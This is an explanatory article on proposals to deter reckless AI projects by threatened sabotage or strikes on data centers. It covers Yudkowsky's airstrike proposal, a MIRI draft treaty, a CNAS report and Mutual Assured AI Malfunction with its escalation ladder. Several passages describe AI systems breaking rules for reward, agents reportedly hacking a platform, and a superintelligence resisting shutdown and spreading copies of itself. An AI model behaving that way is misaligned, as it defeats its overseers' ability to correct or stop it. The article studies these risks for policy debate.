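# Sabotage and preventive strikes as deterrents to reckless AI projects

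## What does it mean to deter an AI project by force?

Deterring an AI project by force means threatening it with sabotage or attack so that the people behind it hold back. Some strategists and AI safety researchers want states to threaten projects that could cause a catastrophe for everyone, including people in countries with no say in them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *Time* in 2023 that countries which agree to halt the most advanced AI work should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a standoff in which rivals answer any bid for AI dominance with sabotage. The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which either side could destroy the other even after absorbing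 a first strike.

Both proposals concern superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built one yet, so the threat would apply to projects that might lead to one.

### What an AI project consists of

A frontier AI project, one working at the limit of what AI can currently do, runs on specialized chips housed in data centers. Leading developers spend far more on the processing power these chips supply, known as compute, than on researchers or data, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, counts neighboring buildings, usually less than 10 kilometers apart, as one AI data center if they share an owner or operator and run hardware specialized for AI.

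The largest of these sites use as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks a site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first for November 2026. Amazon owns the site, and the AI company Anthropic uses it. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, compared with San Diego's average of about 800. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI bases its estimates on satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and believes about four in five estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A large site costs tens of billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that 13 large American sites held about 15 percent of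 all the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide at the time.

One site can also run many kinds of work at once. Colossus 2 serves Anthropic and the coding firm Cursor as well as SpaceXAI, which owns it, so a worrying project may run at the same site as ordinary commercial services.

The main job here is the training run, in which thousands of chips spend weeks or months processing large amounts of text and other data, adjusting billions of numbers until the program performs well. Those numbers, called the model weights, are the finished product, and they fit in a file. Staff write the code, choose the data and develop the methods.

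A missile can destroy chips, cooling plant and power lines, which take money and time to replace, but copies of the weights, code and data in another building would survive. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the same contrast when they argue for export controls, since a state can track and withhold physical chips, while algorithms and data are intangible. Damage to the weights may also be temporary, because developers save their progress as they go. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that they can return to the last good version after sabotage.

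### The two dangers

Advocates of force fear, first, that a rival's project will succeed. A state that built superintelligence and kept control of it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival, even a nuclear-armed one, could resist that state. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a strategic monopoly and distinguish it from a lesser dominance that would leave nuclear deterrence intact. They suggest that AI might undo that deterrence by revealing the locations of missile submarines and mobile launchers, or by enabling a missile defense that could stop a retaliatory strike.

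Whether AI could do any of this is uncertain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that nuclear states could adopt countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. It also cites writers who expect espionage to erode any lead. But a mistaken fear of a first strike could still make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

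The second danger is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about this happening through an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without people, each generation building the next. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times the human pace. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year, perhaps too fast for anyone to follow or correct. They think a recursion run at full speed would probably end in loss of control. By then, it might be impossible to switch the system off. Rendall and colleagues explain that a superintelligence would have reason to prevent its own shutdown, which would thwart almost any goal it might have, and that it could spread copies of itself through the internet.

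The evidence for this second danger is indirect. Rendall and colleagues point to AI systems that already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. They cite reports on the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026, and a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50 percent or higher. They also quote a review by the researcher Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

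A state has reason to fear a rival's AI whether or not the AI obeys its makers. The builder would benefit from a decisive advantage, but a loss of control would harm it along with everyone else, so we need to explain why anyone would risk losing control.

### Why a project's backers may accept the risk

A reckless AI project, as the term is used here, is one whose backers accept a risk of catastrophe that would fall on everyone. They accept it partly because the profit, power or security from success would go mainly to them, while a catastrophe would harm them along with billions of people who had no stake in the project's success. Nothing obliges the backers to count those people's losses, so a gamble that is terrible for the world can look tolerable to them.

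Competition adds to the temptation. A government that expects its rival to build superintelligence anyway will weigh the chance of disaster against the prospect of defeat, and it may see no safe option. Rendall and colleagues add that developers who ignore safety can build powerful AI faster and more easily, which puts pressure on careful developers to cut corners. They also describe the "unilateralist's curse," in which several actors disagree about the danger but any of them can go ahead alone, so the least cautious one decides for all. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aiming at human-level general AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. However, they doubt that the United States and China are locked in a race. In their reading, China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, though American talk of a race might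 persuade it to try.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare the problem to an episode from the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bomb. Some of its scientists feared that the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory, asked the physicist Arthur Compton how much risk of that was acceptable, and Compton set the limit at three in a million. Calculations put the risk below that limit, and the test went ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. They cite the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red," which meant that defeat was worse than the risk of nuclear war.

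Ten percent is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. The comparison is less exact than the arithmetic suggests, because physicists could estimate the chance of igniting the air from known reactions, and nobody has an equivalent calculation for superintelligence. The double-digit figure is also a conjecture about what officials would tolerate under pressure. Compton, too, was setting a limit on behalf of people who knew nothing about the test. Although the episode is no precedent for asking those at risk, it does show how much caution the builders of a new weapon thought they owed them.

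### Threats and strikes

The vocabulary for stopping a reckless AI project by force comes largely from nuclear strategy, particularly the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle 2020) explains Schelling's basic distinction between coercion and brute force. A coercer threatens pain and leaves the target to decide whether to give way, while brute force removes that decision. Destroying a data center with a missile is brute force, but threatening to do so is coercion, and if the threat works, the missile is never fired. A strike can also serve as a warning of the next one.

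Deterrence is coercion that keeps someone from starting something. Biddle gives the example of a sign announcing a burglar alarm. Schelling coined the word "compellence" for threats that make someone act, or stop what they have already begun. In 1956 President Eisenhower used economic and diplomatic threats to make Britain, France and Israel stop the military operations they had begun after Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal. That attempt worked, but the political scientist Alexander Downes reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence succeeds only about 35 percent of the time. One plausible reason is that a state that stops has visibly given in and can't pretend, as a deterred state can, that it never meant to act.

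The difference between deterrence and compellence matters for AI because companies are training frontier models all the time. A warning never to begin an intelligence recursion is deterrence until someone begins one, whereas a demand to shut down a training run already under way is compellence. Such demands have a discouraging historical record, although none of the past cases involved AI.

A deterrent threat can work by denial or by punishment. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail. MIRI gives the example of arming an ally so that it can resist an invasion. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond the failure of the act, as when a government promises sanctions that would hurt an invader even if the invasion succeeded. A threat to sabotage an AI project until it collapses is denial, and a threat against the other industries or armed forces of the state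 behind it is punishment. In *New Challenges in Cross-Domain Deterrence*, written for the research organization RAND, Mallory prefers denial wherever feasible because it gives the deterrer some control over the outcome, while punishment requires the deterrer to keep up the pressure.

A state that does not trust threats to work may attack instead. A preventive strike aims to stop a danger that may arise later. The United States seriously considered one in the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear program. A preemptive strike aims to forestall an attack that the striker believes is imminent. The usual example is Israel's raid on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, though historians still argue over whether Egypt was about to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses both words for attacks on AI projects. Bombing a data center that is half-built or still training a model would ordinarily be preventive,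 because no one can yet use the unfinished model as a weapon.

### Seven conditions for a threat to work

MIRI drew up a checklist for successful deterrence from the general literature, including the strategist Michael Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence*. Much of it depends on the red line, an announced or understood limit whose crossing would bring a response. In American efforts to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, for instance, the implied red line is the start of a large-scale attack, and the threat combines possible military intervention with severe economic penalties. In plain words, the conditions are these:

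1. The other side cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line.
2. The deterrer can monitor the line and will know when someone crosses it.
3. The deterrer can say where the line lies clearly enough for the other side to understand.
4. The other side believes that the deterrer is able to carry out the threat.
5. The other side believes that the deterrer is willing to do so, despite what the response would cost the deterrer itself.
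6. The threatened cost is greater than whatever the other side stands to gain by going ahead.
7. The other side takes costs and benefits into account when it decides.

States have tools that help with some of these. Verification, the methods states use to check that others are keeping to agreed limits, helps with monitoring, which otherwise depends on spies and satellites. An escalation ladder is a ranked series of responses, from spying up to open war. It helps convince the other side that the deterrer is willing to act, because the deterrer can show resolve in small steps and give the other side a chance to back down at each one.

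The seventh condition does not require perfect rationality, but attitudes to risk still matter. Mallory observes that an opponent who seeks out risk is harder to deter and takes more resources to deter, and that one wholly insensitive to risk is impossible to deter. The backers of an AI project may also look risk-seeking to outsiders only because they sincerely believe that the chance of catastrophe is tiny. To deter them, a threat has to outweigh the gains as they see them.

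The list omits one requirement, which Mallory states as the opponent being able to choose compromise. Coercion works only if that condition holds. Biddle makes a similar point with Schelling's example of hostages, in which a kidnapper who kills the hostage removes the other side's reason to concede. In the same way, a state that expects sabotage whatever it does has no reason to restrain its AI project.

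## Who has called for readiness to strike data centers, and on what conditions?

The best-known call for readiness to strike data centers is still Yudkowsky's *Time* article of March 2023. It proposed threatening strikes to enforce a ban that would also bind the countries making the threat. Yudkowsky was responding to an open letter asking AI developers for a six-month pause, which he thought far too short. He wrote that more than 60 years had passed between the first idea of AI and the systems of 2023, and that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. He argued that a failed first attempt would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it.

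### What the 2023 article proposed

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Governments would shut down all large clusters of GPUs, the specialized chips that train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, and lower the cap as developers learned to get the same results with less. He considered one exception, for AI trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology and never on text from the internet, but he would drop it at once if it complicated the ban. If the United States went first, China would need to see that the Americans were not seeking an advantage.

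If intelligence indicated that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, Yudkowsky argued, the members should fear a shooting conflict less than a breach of the halt, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He also wanted governments to say openly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more to them than preventing a full nuclear exchange. Under his proposal, allied nuclear powers would accept some risk of such an exchange to make large training runs less likely.

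Members would act as soon as a cluster was being built, so nobody would have to judge how capable an unfinished model was. But they might also bomb a cluster meant for something harmless. The article gave no figure for "large" and named no body to decide whether the intelligence was good enough to justify a strike.

### Clarifications and criticisms

The article came up at a White House press briefing, and some readers took it as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky replied on Twitter that he had meant conventional weapons and still thought the taboo against using nuclear weapons first made sense. The nuclear risk he had in mind was retaliation by the country whose data center had been hit. But he did mean that members should destroy the data center even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them.

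Yudkowsky wanted the rule announced well in advance. Suppose the United States, Britain and China come to believe that large training runs could kill everyone, and Russia starts building a large cluster. The three allies would attack it even if they were certain of nuclear retaliation, because they would think the cluster more dangerous. If Russia expected them to back down, it would go ahead, and both sides would end up in a war that a plain warning might have prevented. He noted that this holds even if the allies are wrong about the danger, because the risk of war depends on how they will act. In terms of MIRI's checklist, an announcement makes the red line clear but does less to show that the allies are willing to accept the consequences of enforcing it.

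Other critics accused him of advocating violence. He answered that all law ultimately rests on force, and that an effective treaty may require sanctions that starve families or a war that kills people outright. He thought writers should admit this, and he conceded that threatening such things is not very different morally from doing them. But he distinguished sharply between lawful force and private violence. He thinks many zoning laws are wrong, for instance, but would still condemn anyone who shot a city councilor for enforcing them. He also warned that describing a proposed treaty as violence might encourage actual terrorism.

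One critic of the proposed airstrikes pointed out that bombing a country that had not signed a treaty does not enforce the treaty. A supporter replied that a state that stayed out of the Biological Weapons Convention and openly built biological weapons might well face military action from the members. Yudkowsky accepted that most agreements bind only their signatories and called his proposal extraordinary, but argued that a plan needing every country's signature could never work. He cited Israel's destruction of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981 as a precedent. Israel had nuclear weapons and Iraq had none, so the precedent is weaker for the cases that matter most, Russia and China, which could retaliate in ways that Iraq could not.

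Another critic's view of the plan depended on the probability of catastrophe. If disaster is 99 percent likely on the present course, this critic reasoned, a much greater risk of nuclear war is worth accepting, but below 20 percent the plan is insane and bombing Chinese data centers would be suicidal. The probability alone doesn't settle the question, however. A 20 percent chance that everyone dies is an enormous danger, and a policy that reliably removed it could justify a considerable added risk of a war that many people would survive. Rejecting the plan at 20 percent also requires believing that strikes would fail to remove the danger, or that some less violent policy would work as well, and both beliefs are quite reasonable.

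Some people who shared Yudkowsky's fears thought the article would drive away allies. The evidence was anecdotal. One reader showed the article to four friends outside the field and reported that one favored a drastic slowdown after reading it, while another wanted safeguards but found the piece overwrought. Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt the plan. He called it a horrible last resort, and said he had been frank about its downsides partly so that opponents could argue honestly that they were too great.

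### From the article to a draft treaty

Yudkowsky returned to the idea in September 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. The book argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods and understanding would lead to human extinction. Its plan for enforcing a treaty follows the same logic as the article and includes steps to take before an attack. The treaty powers would tell a country outside the treaty that its planned data center frightened them, ask it not to build, and offer it membership with the same rights and duties as other members. If it built anyway, they would destroy the site by cyberattack, sabotage or conventional airstrike, even under threat of nuclear retaliation. The book also suggests limiting unmonitored hardware to about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024.

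Two months later, members of MIRI's technical governance team published the text of a possible treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Their case rests on a much lower probability of extinction than Yudkowsky's. They argue that even a 10 percent chance is far more than governments accept from nuclear plants or anything else they regulate.

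The limits count floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs during training:

- Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be banned.
- Further training of models that already existed when the treaty took effect would be banned above 10²³ FLOP.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need prior approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs would need neither.

The ban would cover models that already exist. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, used about three times the permitted computation, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models over the limit by mid-2025. They call their numbers best guesses, since nobody knows how much computation produces a dangerous model.

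A second limit would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to sit in a declared facility open to inspectors. Running at their full rated speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so someone hiding a small cluster could not easily complete a banned run.

Both limits weaken as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after three years a developer could get the results of a 10²⁴ run with less than 4 percent of the computation. In 2023, Yudkowsky proposed lowering the cap over time. The draft treaty also lets its officials lower the thresholds, and it bans research into better training methods, which is meant to slow the improvement. The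 drafters dislike restricting research, but they think the alternative would eventually be to monitor ordinary home computers, which they consider undesirable and perhaps impossible.

In other ways the draft is more permissive than the article. Existing AI services could continue, and safety testing, medical technology and self-driving cars could receive exemptions. Data centers would remain but be subject to inspection.

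Scher and colleagues say that concentrating the chips in declared facilities would make them easier to watch and to disable, and that the prospect of a credible disabling action strengthens deterrence by denial. A member that declares its data centers therefore also supplies a list of targets. That vulnerability reassures the other members but may also discourage countries from joining.

### Who would decide that someone had broken the rules

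Under the draft treaty, a technical body would run the inspections, and an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would oversee it. On-site inspectors from both countries would have to approve each monitored run in writing. The technical body could order a pause if a model showed worrying abilities. Its director could tighten the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

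Inspectors would not have to prove intent, because the treaty presumes that any unauthorized development beyond the limits is aimed at superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

The council can take active decisions only by consensus, and either the United States or China can veto the technical body. So the council could never order action against either of them, the two countries most able to break the agreement. Scher and colleagues propose that the two countries verify and enforce compliance in parallel, partly so that neither has to rely on the other's word. If one cheated, its rival would have to decide on its own that a breach had occurred and how to respond, though the treaty might give it better evidence than it has today.

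Pressure on non-members begins with export controls on chips and chipmaking machines, followed by diplomacy, visa bans and economic sanctions. If a state or group still works toward superintelligence, members could escalate to other means of disrupting, slowing or impeding the project. That wording is broad enough to cover sabotage and military strikes, and Scher and colleagues compare it with past interventions against countries that violated arms-control agreements. They include a process for settling disputes, meant to minimize what the treaty calls "Protective Actions." They partly keep Yudkowsky's ranking of dangers, as they consider one superintelligence built by a non-member comparable to a mass thermonuclear exchange.

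They concede that there is no political will for such a treaty, and that it would give up the American lead in AI and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They propose it as a goal to reach in stages. If it did come into force, a strike under it would follow a warning, a set of published limits and an offer to join.

### A plan aimed at one rival

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published *Superpowers and AGI*, which focuses instead on competition between the United States and China. Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration. He examines how artificial general intelligence (AGI) would affect that competition. AGI means AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Stokes does not predict whether AGI will arrive, but supposes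 that it is imminent or already exists.

Some of his answers weaken the case for drastic action. He argues that AGI would not automatically give either country geopolitical dominance, because a state might fail to turn the technology into wealth and power. He also finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities, but it is not the guiding aim of China's AI community the way it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. He lists loss of control as one of five ways AGI could shift the balance of power, along with economic growth, influence over information, new weapons and political upheaval.

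The report ends with nine recommendations. One is that the government run a scenario exercise on the circumstances in which the United States might intervene to keep China from building AGI, and how it would do so. Others include diplomatic channels with China on AI, better tracking of the inputs to AGI and of frontier systems' capabilities, and preparations to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Neither the summary nor the list of recommendations mentions bombing.

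In the body of the report, Stokes goes further and considers diplomacy, espionage, cyberattack and military force, including preventive strikes, as ways to stop China from reaching AGI first. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes his judgment that sabotage by cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation." According to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an account on the French site Developpez.com, Stokes ranks strikes as the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. He notes that conventional weapons can reach data centers, but that bombing them would cross a threshold never crossed in US-China relations. Planners would have to choose targets and weapons while weighing the risk of a general war.

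At an online event the week after publication, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He compared this work to that of Cold War officials, who learned how nuclear weapons worked and used that knowledge to develop policy. He called for preparation but left open whether to take the measures, and governments make contingency plans for many wars they hope to avoid. But a government that has already chosen its targets and gathered the intelligence can attack sooner in a crisis.

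### How the report was received

The headlines left out most of these qualifications. Collins (2026) presented the title *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* as Stokes's advice. Wilkins's phrase "time to consider" was more accurate, but Wilkins also wrote that the report assumes AGI is inevitable, when Stokes only supposes its arrival for the sake of analysis.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, objected to the idea even as a contingency. He said that attacking data centers because of how China might or might not use them later would be "the height of recklessness" and could start a war between two nuclear powers. His objection applies to preventive strikes generally, including Yudkowsky's proposal. Yudkowsky would reply that a large training run endangers everyone whatever its owner intends. Stokes can't rely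 on that reply, because much of what he fears from Chinese AGI depends on what China would do with it.

The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) also called the proposal reckless. Its article *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026) used "reckless in the extreme" in the headline and complained that the proposal turned a hypothetical technology into a reason to attack Chinese civilian infrastructure and pushed technological competition toward open war. *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), a video item from Shanghai's 看看新闻全球眼, carried comments by Peng Jiahao of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute under a headline that attributed such talk to American anxiety. These are the views of news outlets and one researcher, and the Chinese government may see the matter differently. Still, they suggest how an exercise meant for American planners can look in China. Stokes announced no red line, so a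 Chinese reader who takes the report as a threat cannot tell what China would have to do to avoid an attack.

### Where the proposals differ

| Proposal | What triggers force | Who authorizes it | Does the striker accept the same limits? | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's *Time* article | A country outside the agreement builds a large GPU cluster | The member countries, by no stated procedure | Yes | Global halt |
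| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | An outsider builds a data center despite a warning and an offer to join | The treaty powers | Yes | Global halt |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Work toward superintelligence continues despite diplomacy and sanctions | Coalition members, with the United States and China enforcing in parallel | Yes, though both powers hold vetoes | Global halt |
| Stokes's report for CNAS | China is close to AGI, or gets it first | The United States government | No | Stopping one rival |

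Mutual Assured AI Malfunction doesn't fit neatly into any of these rows, because each state threatens the others' bids for dominance without having signed an agreement.

If the striker accepts the same limits, the arrangement is fairer and compliance is more tolerable for the other side. Under the draft treaty, if China stopped, inspectors would confirm that the United States had stopped as well. In the situation Stokes describes, if China held back, it could expect the United States to carry on and reach AGI first, the outcome China would most want to avoid. Stokes does not make American restraint part of the bargain, though his diplomatic channels might eventually produce something better.

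The treaty would give a rival more reason to comply than Stokes's exercise would, but it requires an agreement between the United States and China, and neither government has shown any sign of wanting one. Stokes's exercise would be much easier to start because the Pentagon could begin it without China's agreement.

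## How is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction supposed to work?

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the United States and China would each hold back from building superintelligence because each would expect the other to sabotage any project that came close. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published the idea in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It is the main proposal of their *Superintelligence Strategy*, which also covers keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and staying economically competitive.

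### Why rivals would step in

Hendrycks and colleagues think a state that builds superintelligence endangers its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the system, so the rivals have a reason to stop the project even if they don't know which danger they face. An official in Beijing who thinks runaway AI is science fiction should still worry about a superintelligence that obeys Washington.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that Russia would take no comfort from American promises to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. If the system did give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, nobody could hold the Americans to those promises.

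*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in *Time* the same week as the paper, asks American readers to imagine that China has pulled ahead and is on the verge of superintelligence. It argues that the United States might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centers, whether or not China could control what it was building. It says Americans should therefore expect the same from Xi Jinping if their own companies pull ahead, and from Vladimir Putin too, since Russia has little chance of winning the race itself.

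A rival that waits until the superintelligence exists may have waited too long, because an intelligence recursion could turn a small lead into a huge one. Suppose the recursion speeds up progress tenfold, as in the proposal's example, and a rival is six months behind when it starts. By the time the rival reaches the leader's starting point, the leader has made another five years' worth of progress at the earlier pace. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, put China roughly six months behind in 2025.

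Wildeford and Delaney, two AI policy researchers, doubt that such a gap would open. They argue that progress might stay gradual and that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted one. In a comment under their article, a defender of the paper agreed that the gap is what matters, and that states would have less reason to attack if they were confident it would stay small. The defender counted theft as a "maiming attack," the paper's term for attacks on a rival's AI project, because theft narrows the gap. That stretches the term, because the owner can still use a model after it is stolen.

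Some dangerous AI abilities would not lead rival states to sabotage each other's projects. In a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks gave the example of an AI with expert knowledge of viruses. It would mostly help terrorists, so the superpowers would have a common interest in keeping it out of circulation. He thinks abilities that threaten the superpowers themselves, such as finding nuclear submarines, are more likely to provoke sabotage.

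The last step is for the leading state to anticipate all this and decide not to start a project it expects to lose. In Wildeford and Delaney's restatement, China would rather risk war than accept American domination, and the United States would rather give up some AI development than risk war with China. Both can be true because China would be fighting to avoid subjugation, while the United States would only be giving up a chance to win. But if American leaders believed that China would continue its own AI development after they stopped, they would fear domination too and be much less willing to stop.

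Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state loses about as much by halting its program as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well press on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state that raced regardless. Rivals could tie their threats to the riskiest methods, above all recursion, which would push developers toward safer ones. The racing state would also have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. These effects are plausible, but slowing and steering a project achieves much less than deterring it. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect deterrence, because they doubt that any state would press on at all costs.

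### The escalation ladder

The authors arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder with five rungs, and they expect states to climb when the gentler methods fail:

1. **Espionage.** Spies learn what a rival's developers are doing and where they are doing it. This damages nothing, but it tells a government whether to go further.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Hackers or insiders quietly interfere with training or equipment, so that the finished AI is disappointing. The authors put the theft of model weights on this rung as well.
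3. **Overt cyberattack.** An attack visibly disrupts a data center or the power plant that supplies it, or destroys code. The developer knows that someone has attacked.
4. **Physical attack.** A state strikes data centers or their power plants with weapons.
5. **Broader hostilities.** A state attacks many data centers at once, or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

The second, third and fourth rungs work by denial, and threats against a rival's other assets, on the top rung, work by punishment.

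*Superintelligence Strategy* says that physical attacks are probably unnecessary and that states should improve their cyberattacks to avoid them. Training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, so a developer may never realize that a cyberattack was the cause, and the diplomatic damage stays small. However, sabotage that nobody notices can't serve as a warning, because a developer who blames bad luck will try again.

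The lower rungs might also stop working. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better surveillance could make covert sabotage infeasible. If AI projects also became very resistant to cyberattack, deterrence would depend on missiles alone, a situation the paper calls dangerously unstable. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, Barnett and Scher ask whether states could keep sabotaging each other for long, since victims learn from each attack what to defend against.

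A state could try to protect its data centers from the upper rungs of the escalation ladder by building them deep underground. MAIM's proponents estimate that this would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data center and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Cooling the site and adding chips later would be difficult. Rivals would have years to sabotage the construction, and they could still use insiders to sabotage the site once it was finished.

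### Keeping both sides vulnerable

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that this standoff arises without anyone planning it, but that states have to maintain it, as the nuclear powers maintained theirs. It cites the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 as a precedent. Even a defensive shield is alarming in a nuclear standoff, because a country that can stop the other side's missiles can fire its own without fearing retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore agreed to limit their missile defenses and remain vulnerable.

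A fortified data center would cause the same problem under MAIM, because it would protect an attempt to build superintelligence from the sabotage that is supposed to deter it. "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that states agree not to build such sites, and warns that even rumors of one could alarm a rival. The defender who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article added that a state could impose this rule without an agreement, by threatening to attack any large underground data center during construction.

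The parallel with missile defense is imperfect, because good security at an AI company also keeps out criminals and terrorists. Barnett and Scher conclude that the main projects would need security strong enough to stop such groups from stealing their models, but weak enough to let rival governments watch and sabotage the projects. It is hard to see how a company would aim for that level. Hendrycks did not ask American companies to try to keep out a superpower's spies. He told Frazier that doing so would take many years, damage American competitiveness and make the standoff less stable.

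Several other measures would make an attack less likely to start a war. "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that each side know the other's escalation ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data center for the start of a general conflict. It also recommends building data centers in remote places. Nuclear planners followed a similar principle, called city avoidance, when they put missile silos and command posts far from large populations. The power supply also matters, because disabling a plant that serves a city would hurt its residents.

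MAIM can deter only governments that weigh costs and benefits, so *Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes keeping large numbers of AI chips away from extremist groups and rogue regimes. It recommends licenses and records for every sale of high-end chips, and more officers to check that the chips are where the buyer said they would be. New firmware, the basic software built into a chip, could let the chip determine its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometers, which is precise enough to show which country it is in.

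States would also need to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one, which is difficult when a single site can serve the public and train new models at the same time. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. It cites the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let each other fly unarmed aircraft over their territory to look for military preparations. A state that opened its data centers to inspectors would lower the risk of a rival attacking its commercial AI services by mistake.

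Human inspectors might learn trade or military secrets and pass them on. "Superintelligence Strategy" therefore suggests that an AI could do the inspecting. It would examine the code and commands at a site and report only whether the developer was keeping to the agreed limits. The paper calls this idea speculative but increasingly plausible. Both governments would have to trust the inspecting AI, which could be hard for countries that don't trust each other.

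The most cooperative measure is a joint off-switch, which states would control together and could use to shut down AI projects. With an agreement in place, the off-switch could take the place of sabotage, and inspections could take the place of spying. A government could start with spies and hackers and gradually shift to the agreed measures, keeping the old methods available in case the agreement broke down.

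Barnett and Scher describe the same kind of standoff, which they call "Threat of Sabotage." They say its stability depends on how well states can see each other's projects, how well they can sabotage them, and how long a "breakout" would take, meaning a secret advance beyond the permitted level. Rivals have to notice and respond within that time. States could lengthen it by dismantling data centers and chip factories, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Barnett and Scher note that with enough monitoring and dismantling, the standoff would look a lot like the international system for halting AI that they would prefer.

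### How far the comparison with MAD holds

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD) work and argue that MAIM lacks or may lack them. The last column gives answers in defense of MAIM, taken from the paper, from Hendrycks and Khoja, and from the comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article.

| What makes MAD work | Why MAIM may lack it | Answer from MAIM's side |
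|---|---|---|
| The red line is clear: a nuclear launch | AI improves gradually, so no single step obviously calls for a response | A recursion is a usable line, and talks can refine it |
| Each side can see an attack coming | A state could hide a project, and outsiders may misjudge what an AI can do | Frontier projects are few, large and easy to spy on today, and inspections could help later |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI could disguise where an attack came from | MAIM does not require this |
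| The victim can still retaliate after a first strike | Nobody knows whether this would hold after an attack by advanced AI | MAIM does not require this |
| Retaliation is very likely to succeed | Developers can rebuild a site or move their training elsewhere | Uncertainty about this does make MAIM less stable than MAD |
| Nuclear weapons do not launch themselves | An advanced AI might escape control | This is one of the reasons to stop a project |
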